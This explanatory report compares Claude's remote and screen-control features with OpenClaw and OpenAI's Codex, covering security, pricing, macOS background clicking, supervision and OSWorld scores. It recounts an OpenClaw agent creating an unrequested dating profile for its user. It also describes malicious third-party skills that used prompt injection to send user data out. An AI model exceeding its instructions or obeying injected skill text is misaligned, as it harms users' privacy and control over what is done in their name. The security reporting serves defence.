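| Setup | Claude's desktop and phone apps | Bun, a plugin and, for Telegram or Discord, a bot |
| Where the work runs | The user's desktop computer | The machine with the open Claude Code session |
| New task | Claude starts a session for it | Claude works in the existing session |
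| Permission needed while the user is away | Request goes to the phone; denied after ten minutes if unanswered | Request can go to the chat app; session waits for an answer |
| Open to new users in November 2026 | No | Yes, as a research preview |

In Dispatch, a request left unanswered for ten minutes counts as refused, and Claude continues without that action. In Channels, an unanswered request stops the session. Stopping is safer when later steps depend on the missing one, but a programmer could come home to find that Claude stopped five minutes after they left. Any new tasks they sent in the meantime would probably have to wait too.

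On 6 November, Anthropic (2026) added a setting that makes Claude Code refuse any action that would otherwise wait for permission, then continue working. For Channels users, this is similar to Dispatch's behaviour but without the ten-minute wait. Automatic review, now Claude Code's default, should also reduce the number of permission requests sent to a phone.

### Whether Channels can be combined with screen control

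Channels works with sessions in the command-line version of Claude Code, which has its own screen control. Anthropic's *Week 14 · March 30* (2026) explains that users turn on screen control by typing `/mcp` and enabling the `computer-use` entry. In one of its examples, Claude opens an iPhone simulator, goes through an app's opening screens and takes a screenshot of each.

A programmer might well want to request that test from Telegram. Channels and screen control both attach to a session as MCP servers, so they can probably work together, but Anthropic doesn't confirm this in its Channels guides. Only people with access to both could try it, and a company on a Team plan, for example, can enable Channels but not screen control.

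App approvals are the most likely obstacle. Claude Code can relay some approval requests to a phone, and Anthropic's examples are requests to run commands and to write or edit files. Prompts to trust a project or a new MCP server appear only in the terminal. Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude's requests to use an app on the screen can be relayed. If they can't, a task sent from Telegram would stop when Claude first asked to use a new app.

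The user could try to avoid this by approving the simulator before leaving, since app approvals in the command-line version last until the session ends. But the user might still be unable to stop Claude in time while away. The Esc key works only at the Mac, and a Telegram message saying "stop" may not reach Claude until its next turn, after it has finished the clicks the user wanted to prevent.

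## OpenClaw and whether Anthropic was answering it

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and direct through chat apps. By March 2026, its users had been messaging agents from their phones for months, often with Claude as the underlying model. Several commentators concluded that Anthropic's new features were a response to OpenClaw. The evidence is fairly good for Channels but weak for screen control.

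### From Warelay to OpenClaw

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version of OpenClaw as a side project on 24 November 2025. He called it Warelay, short for WhatsApp Relay according to *Agents Unleashed*. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026), he wanted to see what would happen if a language model had a lasting memory, access to tools and a way to talk to people through messaging apps.

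Steinberger had called his own AI assistant Clawd, in honour of Claude, and in early January he renamed the project Clawdbot. Anthropic complained that the new name sounded too much like its trademark, and VentureBeat reported that the company sent a cease-and-desist letter. On 27 January Steinberger changed the name to Moltbot, which kept the lobster theme. He didn't like how that sounded either, and three days later he settled on OpenClaw.

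The project became famous over the same days. A post on the forum Hacker News drew attention to it in late January, and the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, a social network meant for AI agents, at about the time of the first renaming. By 2 March, OpenClaw had 247,000 stars and 47,700 forks on GitHub, where its code is published. A star is a bookmark and a fork is a modifiable copy, so these numbers measure interest better than use.

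On 14 February, a month before Anthropic's launches, Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. He said a non-profit foundation would look after OpenClaw, which he had created and which was the best-known agent for running Claude from a chat app.

### A local program with a model of the user's choice

OpenClaw runs on the user's machine and relies on a separate AI model that the user picks, such as Claude, one of OpenAI's GPT models or the Chinese model DeepSeek. People talk to it through WhatsApp, Telegram, Signal, Discord or a similar service.

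Suppose a freelance web designer wants to find local restaurants with slow websites, a typical job for the small businesses that use OpenClaw to look for customers:

1. The designer sends the request from a phone through WhatsApp.
2. The OpenClaw program on the designer's computer receives it and sends it to the chosen model, along with descriptions of the available skills.
3. The model picks a skill for checking websites, reads its instructions and asks the program to run the necessary tools.
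4. The program runs them and returns the results to the model, which may ask for more.
5. When the list is ready, the program sends it back through WhatsApp.

A skill is a folder with a file named SKILL.md, containing a description and instructions in ordinary text. Some skills come with OpenClaw. Users can install others for all their work or keep them in the workspace for one project, and a workspace skill overrides the others. The designer could copy the standard website check, add a rule about mobile phones and use the new version only for restaurants. Anyone else who can put files in that workspace can also replace a skill the designer trusts.

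OpenClaw can also start work without a new message. Krebs on Security (2026) described it as designed to act "proactively", and wrote that such agents blur the line between a trusted colleague and an insider threat. Many enthusiasts bought a Mac mini, Apple's small desktop computer, so the agent could run day and night.

### Who tested its security, and what they found

A skill is a set of instructions the agent is supposed to follow, so a user who installs a malicious one gives the agent the attacker's instructions directly. An attacker who plants a sentence on a web page, by contrast, has to trick the agent into following it.

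In January 2026, Cisco's AI security researchers found that a third-party OpenClaw skill sent data out of the user's system and used prompt injection without the user noticing. They also criticised the public collection of skills for lacking adequate checks on uploads. Because they demonstrated the attack with only one skill, their findings don't show how common it is.

Koi Security's count in February was more informative on that point. The company found 341 malicious skills, or 12% of the marketplace according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, which implies a total of about 2,800. If a user had picked five skills at random, the chance of getting at least one malicious skill would have been

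1 − 0.88⁵ ≈ 47%.

The count shows that choosing skills from the marketplace without checking them was dangerous. It is not an estimate of how many users were harmed, because people don't choose skills at random and the count doesn't include how often they installed the bad ones.

A third finding concerns installations that outsiders could reach over the internet. The Institute cites SecurityScorecard, another security company, for a count of more than 135,000 such installations that leaked API keys and other login credentials. The Next Web gives the same number as an estimate of all the OpenClaw installations running in early April. Both descriptions can be right only if every installation was exposed. Even on the lower-risk reading, in which the number is the total, many people were running an agent they had not secured.

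In March, China's government restricted OpenClaw at state agencies, state-owned companies and banks, citing leaks, unauthorised deletion of data and high energy use. The restriction was a precaution and provides no new test results. Meanwhile, several Chinese local governments were offering support to companies that built on OpenClaw.

OpenClaw's developers acknowledged its risks. One maintainer, known as Shadow, warned that the project was far too dangerous for anyone who couldn't use a command line. Fortune (2026) noted the security pages in OpenClaw's documentation, but also quoted the researcher Shea-Blymyer, who said that more access makes an agent both more interesting and more dangerous. Fixing bugs would not remove that problem, which also applies to Claude on a Mac.

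The foundation released version 2.0 on 30 August. Its team had set out to simplify installation and rebuild the browser app, as TechSpot's *OpenClaw 2.0 lands with an easier setup and a rebuilt browser app* (2026) reported. The Register objected that the easier setup would bring in more people without making the software secure by default. It listed three weaknesses:

- OpenClaw did not encrypt the passwords and API keys it kept on disk, so a program that could read the files could take them.
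- The sandbox for untrusted code was off until the user enabled it.
- People could share a session, but no barrier in the network or file system separated them.

This criticism carries more weight than the early findings because by August the developers had received seven months of warnings. In November, *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams* (Perry, 2026) still described OpenClaw as very useful but a major security challenge.

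None of this proves that OpenClaw's code has more flaws than Anthropic's. Anyone can read OpenClaw's code, while outsiders have to study the Claude app through its behaviour and the files it leaves on a Mac. The unsafe defaults and the malicious skills are better grounds for concern than the number of published flaws.

### Were the March releases a response?

Anthropic released Dispatch, Channels and screen control within a week, seven weeks after OpenClaw's surge. The press immediately connected the releases to OpenClaw. A CNBC report carried by OODA Loop described screen control as part of an attempt to "rival the viral OpenClaw", and The Information ran a piece by Drew titled *Claude is Gaining on OpenClaw*. VentureBeat quoted the YouTuber Matthew Berman as saying of Channels, "They've BUILT OpenClaw." The Harvard Business School AI Institute counted Dispatch among the products OpenClaw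 had inspired.

These are outsiders' interpretations, and most rest on the same two facts, the dates and the resemblance between the products. None includes a document or statement from Anthropic about its reasons, so more headlines don't make the case stronger.

Channels resembles OpenClaw most closely. Anthropic already let people reach Claude Code from a phone with Remote Control, and two days before Channels it had released Dispatch, which used Claude's own app. Channels then added Telegram and Discord, which OpenClaw users already relied on. Supporting other companies' chat apps makes more sense if Anthropic wanted to win over developers used to OpenClaw than if it only wanted to offer remote access.

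Anthropic was working on screen control well before OpenClaw existed. It had offered computer use to developers since October 2024 and had put Claude into users' browsers in August 2025. Claude had also recently become much better at the task. Felix Rieseberg, who leads engineering for Cowork, agreed in Latent Space's *Why Anthropic Thinks AI Should Have Its Own Computer* that computer use had been barely usable a year earlier. If Anthropic was waiting for the models to improve, it would have released the feature at about this time even without OpenClaw.

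Cowork itself can't have been a reply to OpenClaw's popularity, because Anthropic released it on 12 January, about two weeks before the surge. In an April interview, published as The Transcript Desk's *Anthropic Just Changed Software Again*, Rieseberg traced Cowork to December 2025, when he saw people without programming experience learning to use a terminal just to use Claude Code. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, told him to ship something by Friday, and he bargained for Monday. The team finished in about ten days, using parts from earlier prototypes, some of them a year and a half old.

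That history explains why Anthropic wanted an agent for office work, but not the timing of the March features. Rieseberg also said his team usually doesn't plan more than a month ahead and can build several versions of an idea quickly, so seven weeks was plenty of time to notice OpenClaw and respond. But a team that releases something almost every week will often do so soon after a rival's success, so the timing alone is weak evidence either way.

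Anthropic's purchase of Vercept gives only limited support to the argument that Anthropic was not responding to OpenClaw. Anthropic announced the purchase on 25 February, after OpenClaw had become famous and Steinberger had joined OpenAI. The talks may have begun earlier, but the announcement date is consistent with either a planned investment in computer use or a hurried response to a competitor.

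The launch announcement doesn't name OpenClaw. Velasco's *Anthropic's Claude AI Gains Ability To Use Your Computer Like A Human* reproduces Anthropic's description of the feature, but the comparison with OpenClaw is Velasco's own. Companies seldom advertise a rival in launch material, and Anthropic had just made OpenClaw change its name, so the omission is very weak evidence about whether Anthropic was responding to it.

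Rieseberg came closest to discussing the subject in the Latent Space interview, published on 17 March. One of the hosts suggested that people liked running OpenClaw on a Mac mini because the agent had its own computer, while an agent on their main computer got in their way. Rieseberg answered without mentioning OpenClaw. He said he had considered giving Claude a second pointer, but that operating systems assume only one person is working. He listed other possibilities, including having Claude wait until the user stepped away and then take over. Anthropic released something much like that six days later. Rieseberg, Cowork's chief engineer, was considering the same problem that OpenClaw users had solved with a spare computer, but the interview doesn't show that they gave him the idea.

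In the April interview he explained Cowork's success by demand that had already existed, and OpenClaw did not come up.

Some of the similarities have a separate origin. Cowork's skills are also text files of instructions for a job, such as which website to use to book a business trip. Rieseberg said that Anthropic's skills grew out of an internal prototype whose developers needed data from a company database. They wrote Claude a page of instructions instead of building a special tool, and this worked so well that they tried it elsewhere.

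OpenClaw probably influenced Channels, and it may have made Anthropic hurry with Dispatch. Anthropic would very likely have given Claude control of the Mac even without OpenClaw. OpenAI gave its Codex agent control of the Mac in April, which suggests that the large companies were working toward the same feature, though OpenClaw's popularity could have hurried both Anthropic and OpenAI.

### The dispute over Claude subscriptions

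In April, Steinberger accused Anthropic of copying OpenClaw's popular features into its own closed harness and then moving to "lock out open source", according to The Next Web. A harness is the software that gives a model tools and carries out its requests. The "lock out" referred to a change in what Anthropic's subscribers could do with their plans.

Many people had been running OpenClaw on Claude through a flat-rate Pro or Max subscription. On 4 April, Anthropic stopped covering this use under those plans. To continue, users had to pay for what the agent consumed, either by buying "extra usage" or by using an API key. Anthropic offered a one-time credit worth a month's subscription and discounts of up to 30% on extra usage bought in advance. Steinberger and Dave Morin, an investor, had asked Anthropic to soften the change, but said they only managed to delay it by a week.

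Cherny said the subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools" and that Anthropic was prioritizing customers of its own products and API. The first reason is easy to believe, because an agent that runs all day uses far more computing than a person who types questions. Prioritizing its own customers also gave Anthropic a commercial advantage, since Claude Code remained included in the subscription.

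It is unclear how much Anthropic was losing. The Next Web wrote that one OpenClaw instance could use $1,000 to $5,000 worth of API access in a day, which over a 30-day month would be at least 150 times the price of a $200 plan. The same article gives a much smaller figure for heavy users, a gap of more than five times between subscription prices and API rates. Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead — Long Live OpenClaw* supports the smaller figure. Its author, a self-described demanding user who used OpenClaw for coding, document review and file sorting, faced costs of $25 to $50 a day. That comes to $750 to $1,500 a month, or roughly four to seven and a half times the $200 plan. A gap of that size would still be a good reason to change the terms, and the author had expected the change.

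Anthropic had restricted outside tools before the April limit. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic刚说免费送Agent额度，结果2小时后就反悔了* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, Anthropic made a server change early in the year that stopped several of these tools from working, and in mid-February it revised its terms to allow subscription logins only for Claude Code and Claude's own apps. At least part of the restriction came before the March launches, which doesn't fit Steinberger's order of events.

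Anthropic then changed direction twice. In May it announced that subscribers would get a separate monthly credit for outside agents, including OpenClaw. Users reacted badly, and Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) described replies that accused the company of "gaslighting". The credit was due to start on 15 June, but Anthropic withdrew it about two hours after confirming it.

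The rules since then have been hard to follow. In June, Anthropic's notice about its toolkit for building agents on Claude, *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026), stated that use through third-party apps would "still draw from your subscription limits". Yet in July, Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026) reproduced a warning from another outside agent, Pi, that such use was billed separately and did not count towards the plan. Anthropic's current terms for Claude Code also forbid outside developers from offering a Claude login in their own products or sending requests through a subscriber's plan.

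These statements may apply to different ways of connecting to Claude. A tool that starts the user's own unmodified copy of Claude Code seems more likely to be allowed than one that logs in to Claude by itself. But Anthropic's June notice doesn't mention OpenClaw, and the company reserves the right to enforce its terms without warning. An October update added monthly API credits, which work with an API key, to the Max, Ultra and Team plans. Anyone who depends on OpenClaw with Claude would be safest using a key and setting a spending limit.

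The dispute is better evidence of a pricing problem than of a plan to eliminate a competitor. Anthropic kept selling OpenClaw users access to Claude throughout, and the credit it abandoned would have made that access cheaper. Still, Anthropic must have noticed that subscribers had a new financial reason to choose its own agent just after that agent gained OpenClaw's most popular features.

### Choosing between them

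| | OpenClaw | Claude Cowork and Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Public, under the permissive MIT licence | Proprietary, with some public plugins |
| Model | Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and others | Claude |
| Isolation by default | None in version 2.0, with an optional sandbox | Virtual machine for Cowork's commands, but none for screen control |
| Price | Free software, plus the model and any extra hardware | From $20 a month, within usage limits |

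OpenClaw's openness matters most when a supplier changes its terms. Users who disliked Anthropic's April terms could switch to another company's model and keep their skills, their chat apps and the agent's memory. A Cowork subscriber in a similar dispute would have to move to a different product. Developers can also change OpenClaw without Steinberger's permission. NanoClaw, one of its offshoots, runs agents in containers because its makers considered the original too exposed.

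Most people will never read the code, though, and for them Anthropic's product has the advantage that one company makes the model, the app and the permission rules. Velasco thought it might suit people who wanted something that would "just work". Anthropic also checks the plugins it allows for Channels, a large improvement on a marketplace where one skill in eight was malicious.

Cowork and OpenClaw are closer on isolation than the table suggests. Rieseberg argued in the April interview that Cowork's virtual machine gave "hard guarantees" about what Claude could reach, and OpenClaw offers nothing comparable unless the user sets it up. But Cowork loses that advantage when Claude controls the screen. Someone who runs OpenClaw on a spare Mac mini, with separate accounts and no personal files, may be better protected than someone who lets Claude use their main computer. Most of that protection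 disappears if the owner logs in to their usual email and bank on the Mac mini.

If a user runs OpenClaw at home with Claude or GPT as the model, the text of any private document the agent reads still goes to Anthropic's or OpenAI's servers.

Whether OpenClaw or a Claude subscription costs less depends on how much work the agent does. The Next Web estimated that a task through OpenClaw costs $0.50 to $2.00 at Anthropic's metered rates. In August, ChangeRadar's *Claude · Anthropic* (2026) still listed Pro at $20 a month and Max from $100. A month of Pro therefore costs as much as 10 to 40 OpenClaw tasks, and a month of the cheapest Max plan as much as 50 to 200. Someone who needs an agent once a week would pay less with OpenClaw, while a daily user would usually pay less with a subscription, as long as its limits are high enough. Running OpenClaw on a cheaper model could make it less expensive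 for daily users too, but if they bought a new Mac mini for it, the savings would take a long time to cover the price.

Neither product gives users much recourse if their agent causes harm. Anthropic holds users responsible for what Claude does on their computers, and OpenClaw's MIT licence provides it without any warranty. It is also harder to establish who is at fault when an OpenClaw agent makes a mistake. In February a computer science student, Jack Luo, discovered that his OpenClaw agent had created a profile for him on MoltMatch, an experimental dating site for agents, and was screening possible partners. He had told it to explore what it could do and connect to services for agents, but he hadn't asked for a dating profile. The fault could lie with Luo's broad instruction, the model that interpreted it, the program that carried it out or the site that accepted the result. If Claude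 did the same through Cowork, Luo would know which company to complain to, because Anthropic makes both the model and the program.

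## Control in the background: Claude and OpenAI's agent on the Mac

Subscribers who let Claude use their only Mac in March 2026 had to stop working while it did so, whereas OpenClaw users who bought a Mac mini could keep working on their main computer while the agent used the other one. A Mac has one pointer and normally sends typing to one window at a time, and Thurrott's *Anthropic’s Claude Can Now Control a Mac and Complete Tasks* reported that Claude took control of both the mouse and the keyboard. Anthropic's program also hid the other apps. A Chinese article, 华尔街见闻's *Claude后台接管电脑，真·赛博替身！人机并行时代来了*, called this awkward because each click pulled the owner's pointer away and the owner could only watch until Claude finished.

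Claude therefore took up the Mac for as long as a task lasted. That made the feature a poor choice for someone who spends the day at the same computer, though it didn't matter to the person in Anthropic's launch video, who was on the way to a meeting.

### The September change

Anthropic announced on 2 September 2026 that Claude could work in the background on a Mac. The Taiwanese site KOCPC reproduced the announcement with its date. 凤凰网's *Anthropic升级Claude Code/Cowork，可后台操控用户Mac* (2026) gave 3 September, probably because of the time difference. People who already had computer use turned on got the new mode without changing anything.

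On macOS 15 or later, Claude works in background windows and leaves the owner's pointer and keyboard alone. Anthropic says on its help page that Claude "generally waits" while the owner is typing, and that it asks permission the first time in each session that a task needs the full screen. This wording implies that Claude could take over the screen again later in the session without asking.

The earlier requirements, including app approvals, still apply. KNTS noted in *Claude Code can now use your Mac in the background* that the update didn't turn Claude into "a fully unattended assistant". Windows users didn't get background mode, and Macs with older systems presumably keep the March behaviour.

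Users who prefer the March behaviour can change "How Claude uses the apps you allow" to "Full control" in the computer-use settings. Claude then takes over the screen while it works. This suits someone who wants to watch a delicate task, or whose app ignores clicks sent from the background. The help page doesn't specify whether Claude also goes back to hiding other apps in this mode.

### How a program clicks without moving the pointer

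Anthropic's help page describes what background mode does but not how it works. Two developers have explained how they built similar software while trying to reproduce OpenAI's feature. Bonacci's *Inside macOS window internals* (2026) describes an open-source program called Cua Driver, and Bridge's *macOS can support two cursors at the same time* describes a different method. These accounts show how background control can work, but not how Anthropic or OpenAI does it.

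Programs usually simulate a click by adding it to the stream of events that also carries input from the physical mouse. As a side effect, macOS moves the owner's pointer to the place of the click.

The simplest way to avoid this is the accessibility interface that Apple provides for screen readers. A program can use it to read an app's list of controls, press a button or fill in a text field. The app carries out the action internally, so its window doesn't have to be in front. Bridge found that an agent could often finish whole tasks this way in Apple's own apps, such as Finder and TextEdit. But the list of controls is often incomplete for Chrome when it is in the background, and for Slack, Discord and other apps built with Electron, a toolkit based on Chrome's browser engine.

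For those apps, the program can send a click to one app directly, without using the shared stream. Many apps ignore clicks while their window is inactive, so Bridge first makes the window active without bringing it to the front:

1. The program starts intercepting the messages that would tell the owner's current app it is no longer in front.
2. It sends the background app a message that it is now active.
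3. It sends a click to the middle of the background window. A Mac app usually treats the first click on an inactive window as a request to activate it, so the click doesn't press anything.
4. It sends the real click as two events, button down and button up, 30 milliseconds apart.
5. It keeps intercepting messages until the session ends, so the owner's app stays in front.

During this time, the coloured buttons in the corner of both windows light up as if each were active. This may be why Claude waits while the owner types, since a mistake in switching windows could send the owner's keystrokes to the wrong app. Anthropic gives no reason for the pause.

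The developers disagree about whether Apple's public function for sending clicks is enough. Bonacci used SkyLight, a part of macOS that Apple doesn't document for outside developers, after finding that Chrome ignored clicks sent with the public function. Cua Driver also sends a decoy click to (−1, −1), a point outside every window, because Chrome blocks some actions unless it has just received a click. Bridge found the public function sufficient, and found the SkyLight method of activating windows unstable.

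Neither method works in every case. In Cua Driver, right-clicks on web pages arrive as left-clicks. The 3D program Blender and many games accept clicks only from the ordinary stream, so Cua Driver has to bring them to the front. Claude may ask for the full screen for the same reason, though Anthropic doesn't explain which tasks need it.

Both methods also depend on undocumented behaviour, and Bridge says its own "may even rely on bugs". Apple could break either one with a macOS update. If Anthropic uses a similar method, that might explain why it requires macOS 15, but this is a guess.

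### OpenAI's earlier version

OpenAI released background control of the Mac on 16 April 2026, 24 days after Anthropic launched screen control and 139 days before Claude could work in the background. OpenAI's *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026) announced that Codex, the company's coding agent, could use Mac apps "with its own cursor". Several agents could run at once without disturbing the owner's work in other apps.

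Clicking in the background doesn't require a second cursor, which Bridge calls "visual theater", but the cursor does show the owner where the agent is working. MacStories' *OpenAI’s New Codex App Has the Best ‘Computer Use’ Feature* reported that the cursor wiggles while the model is thinking.

The feature came from Sky, a Mac app that OpenAI had bought along with its team. MacStories found Sky's program among the files of the Codex app. According to the reviewer, Codex mainly reads each window's accessibility tree and falls back on screenshots and simulated clicks, while Claude's version at the time relied on screenshots, clicks and some AppleScript.

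In a day of testing, the reviewer had Codex collect updates from Slack and two other apps while the reviewer answered email. Codex also installed dozens of shortcuts in Apple's Shortcuts app and was still checking them after six hours. The reviewer thought Codex was more precise than Claude and called it the best feature of its kind. One day with one tester is weak evidence for a ranking, and the reviewer compared Codex with Claude's March version.

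MacStories also mentioned that Sky had run on Claude models in 2025, when the reviewer found it slower than Codex but still very good. Claude could therefore already work with a program that read the accessibility tree, so Anthropic chose screenshots for its own software in March even though the model didn't require them.

OpenAI changed the product several times before Anthropic caught up:

- In May, it let Codex use apps while the Mac was locked.
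- In June, it extended computer use to the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, as *Now in Europe*, a post on its community forum, announced.
- By August, it had moved Codex into the ChatGPT desktop app, according to 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT for Mac adds opt-in Computer History feature, replacing Chronicle*.

OpenAI had also added Windows support, but Codex took over the pointer and the foreground on Windows, according to The Tech Outlook's *OpenAI rolls out Windows support for Codex’s Computer Use*. In *Anthropic upgrades Claude’s computer use to run in the background on Mac*, Hall credited OpenAI with bringing background control to the Mac first.

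### Permissions and limits compared

Both companies require the Accessibility and Screen Recording permissions in macOS and ask the owner to approve individual apps. The OpenAI column below, except for the entry on Windows, is based on OpenAI's April announcement and the May version of its *Computer Use* guide.

| | Claude | OpenAI's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Background control on the Mac | Since 2 September 2026 | Since 16 April 2026 |
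| How long an app approval lasts | One session, or 30 minutes through Dispatch | Until the owner removes it, if they choose "Always allow" |
| Several tasks on screen at once | One session at a time, unless background mode has changed this | Several agents in parallel |
| Terminal apps | Clicking but no typing | Barred |
| Use while the Mac is locked | Not mentioned on the help page | Yes, if the owner turns it on |
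| Background mode on Windows | No | No |

"Always allow" saves the owner from repeated prompts, but it is a poor fit for background work. Someone who chooses it for Mail in May may have forgotten by October, when an unrelated task can open Mail without asking, possibly behind other windows. OpenAI recommends it only for apps that the owner trusts the agent to use automatically, and *Using your computer and browser* explains how to remove apps from the list. Claude's approvals are safer because they expire even if the owner forgets them.

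Anthropic could probably relax its one-session limit for background work, because sending clicks directly to separate apps removes much of the reason for it.

OpenAI is stricter about terminals, barring Codex from using them because commands typed there could bypass its security rules. Codex also can't control itself, log in as an administrator or approve the Mac's security and privacy prompts. It may ask for confirmation before a sensitive or disruptive action, even in an app the owner has approved.

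The two agents differ most when the owner locks the Mac. Gioino had to leave a laptop unlocked at the office to test Dispatch. With OpenAI's locked mode, Codex temporarily unlocks the Mac when a task sent from another device needs an app, and covers every display to hide the desktop from passers-by. MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked* (2026) described an overlay with the words "Codex is Using Your Mac". If somebody touches the keyboard or mouse, Codex locks the Mac again and can't unlock it until the owner unlocks it by hand.

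This protects against a curious colleague much better than leaving the laptop unlocked, but the owner has to let OpenAI install a component that takes part in unlocking the Mac. OpenAI says other programs can't use the component to get into the Mac, but a flaw in it could be more serious than one in an ordinary app.

### An owner who is present but not watching

In March, an owner who stayed at the Mac had little to do except watch Claude. With background mode, the owner can still stop Claude quickly but is busy with something else. Neither company reports how often people check on an agent in this situation, so the effects on supervision can only be inferred.

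Suppose the owner looks at Claude's window for 5 seconds every two minutes, and Claude opens the wrong Slack conversation for 10 seconds. If the mistake is equally likely to begin at any moment, the chance that the owner sees any of it is

(5 + 10) / 120 = 12.5%.

An owner who watched throughout would have seen the conversation on screen for the full 10 seconds. The difference matters most for actions that leave no obvious trace or that the owner can't undo, such as reading a private conversation or sending a message. It matters less for a wrong figure in a spreadsheet, which will still be there when the owner checks the result.

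Both companies advise users to supervise the agent. Anthropic tells them to "monitor Claude’s work—especially early on", and OpenAI tells them to cancel a task if Codex starts using the wrong window and to "stay present" for payments, passwords and security settings. But people use background mode to get on with something else, and the agent's window may be completely hidden behind their own document, so they can be present to answer a prompt but won't notice a wrong click unless they check the window.

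Permission prompts are also likely to get less attention when they interrupt other work. Claude Code users already approve nearly all of them, and someone interrupted while writing has even more reason to click "allow" and carry on.

It is also unclear whether the Esc key is an emergency stop in this mode, as it is in full-screen work. If it is, a user who pressed Esc to close a dialog box in their own document would stop Claude by accident, and the dialog would stay open because Anthropic's program intercepts the key press. On its help page, Anthropic says only that users can stop Claude "at any point".

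Screenshots raise a separate privacy problem. In full-screen work, the owner can see roughly what Claude sees, but background software can also capture windows covered by others. Bonacci used Cua Driver to let Claude Code read a design in Figma and a document in Preview without bringing either to the front.

For example, an owner might be writing a report while Claude looks for an invoice in a Mail window behind it. If a message from the owner's doctor arrives, its first lines appear in the message list, and Claude's next screenshot could include them before the owner knows the message exists. Anthropic's advice to close sensitive files before starting wouldn't help, because the message arrives after Claude has started.

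Background mode could also improve privacy if Anthropic captures only the window Claude is using, because the screenshots would then leave out the owner's own work. 华尔街见闻 reports that Claude captures the current window, but the warning on Anthropic's help page covers anything visible on the screen. Until Anthropic clarifies this, it is safer for owners to assume that the screenshots may include their work.

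The owner and the agent can still interfere with each other because they share the same files and often the same logins. OpenAI suggests that people who want to keep browsing ask Codex to use a different browser. The Mac's clipboard can probably cause problems too. If Claude copies a customer's address just before the owner pastes into a chat, the address could end up in the chat.

For work that would be hard to undo, such as sending a contract to a client, the owner is better off choosing "Full control" and watching until Claude finishes. Searching a folder or testing an app is better done in the background, as long as the owner checks the result.

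## How reliably Claude operates a computer

Anthropic warned at launch that complex tasks sometimes need a second try, but gave no failure rate. The best-known evidence comes from OSWorld, a benchmark of short tasks in real desktop software. Claude's score rose from 14.9% in October 2024 to 86% in August 2026, passing the human score of about 72%. Claude has done much worse on jobs that take a person an hour or two.

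### What OSWorld measures

XLANG Lab, a research group at the University of Hong Kong, released the OSWorld benchmark in April 2024. *OSWorld* (2024) describes 369 tasks, each with scripts that prepare a computer and check the result. Most evaluations leave out eight tasks that need Google Drive, so scores usually cover the other 361.

In a typical task, the agent gets a simulated Linux computer with a presentation open and a request to duplicate the last two slides. When the agent stops, a script compares the machine's state with the correct one. It doesn't check the steps the agent took, so an agent that makes three mistakes and fixes them scores the same as one that makes none. About 8% of the requests are impossible, and the agent passes those by recognising that they can't be done.

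Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed every task and found most of them simple. It cites a count by Abhyankar and colleagues, in which most tasks needed fewer than ten clicks, keystrokes or text entries. The median is six, which is enough to fill the background layer of an open image with green. Only 12% of tasks take more than 20. People finished the median task in two minutes.

The human testers were college students, and some probably had to learn unfamiliar programs as they went. They also faced ambiguous instructions and faulty tasks. Their 72% success rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often office workers succeed at their own routine tasks, and an agent that beats it could still be less reliable than the Mac's owner.

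In July 2025, XLANG Lab released a revised version of OSWorld. According to its *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), about ten people had worked for two months on more than 300 reported problems. Some websites had changed or started blocking automated visitors, and some checking scripts rejected correct work. One task, for example, asked the agent to join two data files without explaining what to do with the second header row, so the team decided to accept any sensible answer. The team mostly changed the checking scripts and left the tasks alone where it could, but scores from before and after the revision aren't strictly comparable. Epoch AI found that the team had since changed about another 10% of the instructions.

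### Claude's scores on the short tasks

Several of the 2026 figures below come from secondary sources. Wizwand's *Computer Use on OSWorld (Verified)* lists scores for models from early 2026, CodingFleet reproduces Anthropic's June comparison, and Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) copies the OSWorld team's verified results.

| Date | Model | Version | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
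| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Original | 14.9% | Screenshots only |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Original | 22.0% | More steps allowed |
| July 2025 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Verified | 43.9% | Run by XLANG Lab |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Verified | 66.3% | Date of listing |
| February 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Verified | 72.5% | Reported by Anthropic |
| June 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Verified | 76.2% | Anthropic's comparison |
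| June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Verified | 78.7% | Anthropic's comparison |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Verified | 83.4% | Anthropic's comparison |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Verified | 85.0% | Anthropic's comparison |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Verified | 86.0% | Official run, 100 steps |

When screen control came out in March, Sonnet 4.6 had just reached the human score. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was slightly ahead of it at 75%.

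Changes in how a company runs the test can move a score by several points. In 2024, Anthropic gained 7.1 points by letting the same model take more steps. Anthropic first reported 79.6% for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with restricted access, then replaced that figure after revising its test program. Steel.dev, which tracks benchmark results, lists the model at 85.4%. R&D World attributes a shift in Anthropic's OSWorld figures to a repaired zoom tool and an increase in the model's output limit from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens. A gap of two or three points between rival models is therefore weak evidence that one is better, unless the same people tested both in the same way.

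The checking also still contains errors. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Two AI models judged every run, and two groups of people judged 104 of them, including every run on which the models disagreed. Ten of the 57 OSWorld failures (17.5%) were not the agent's fault. In eight, the agent had done the task but the checking script rejected its work. The other two came from broken tasks, one of which required the battery percentage of a simulated computer with no battery.

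If scripts wrongly rejected the same share of Sonnet 4.6's failures, its true score would have been about four points higher. But Dong and colleagues looked only at failures, so they couldn't count the attempts that scripts wrongly passed. Epoch AI found that some scripts were too lenient. In one task, the agent has to zoom out a little on a spreadsheet, but the script accepts any reduction, even to an unreadable 10%.

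### Longer tasks

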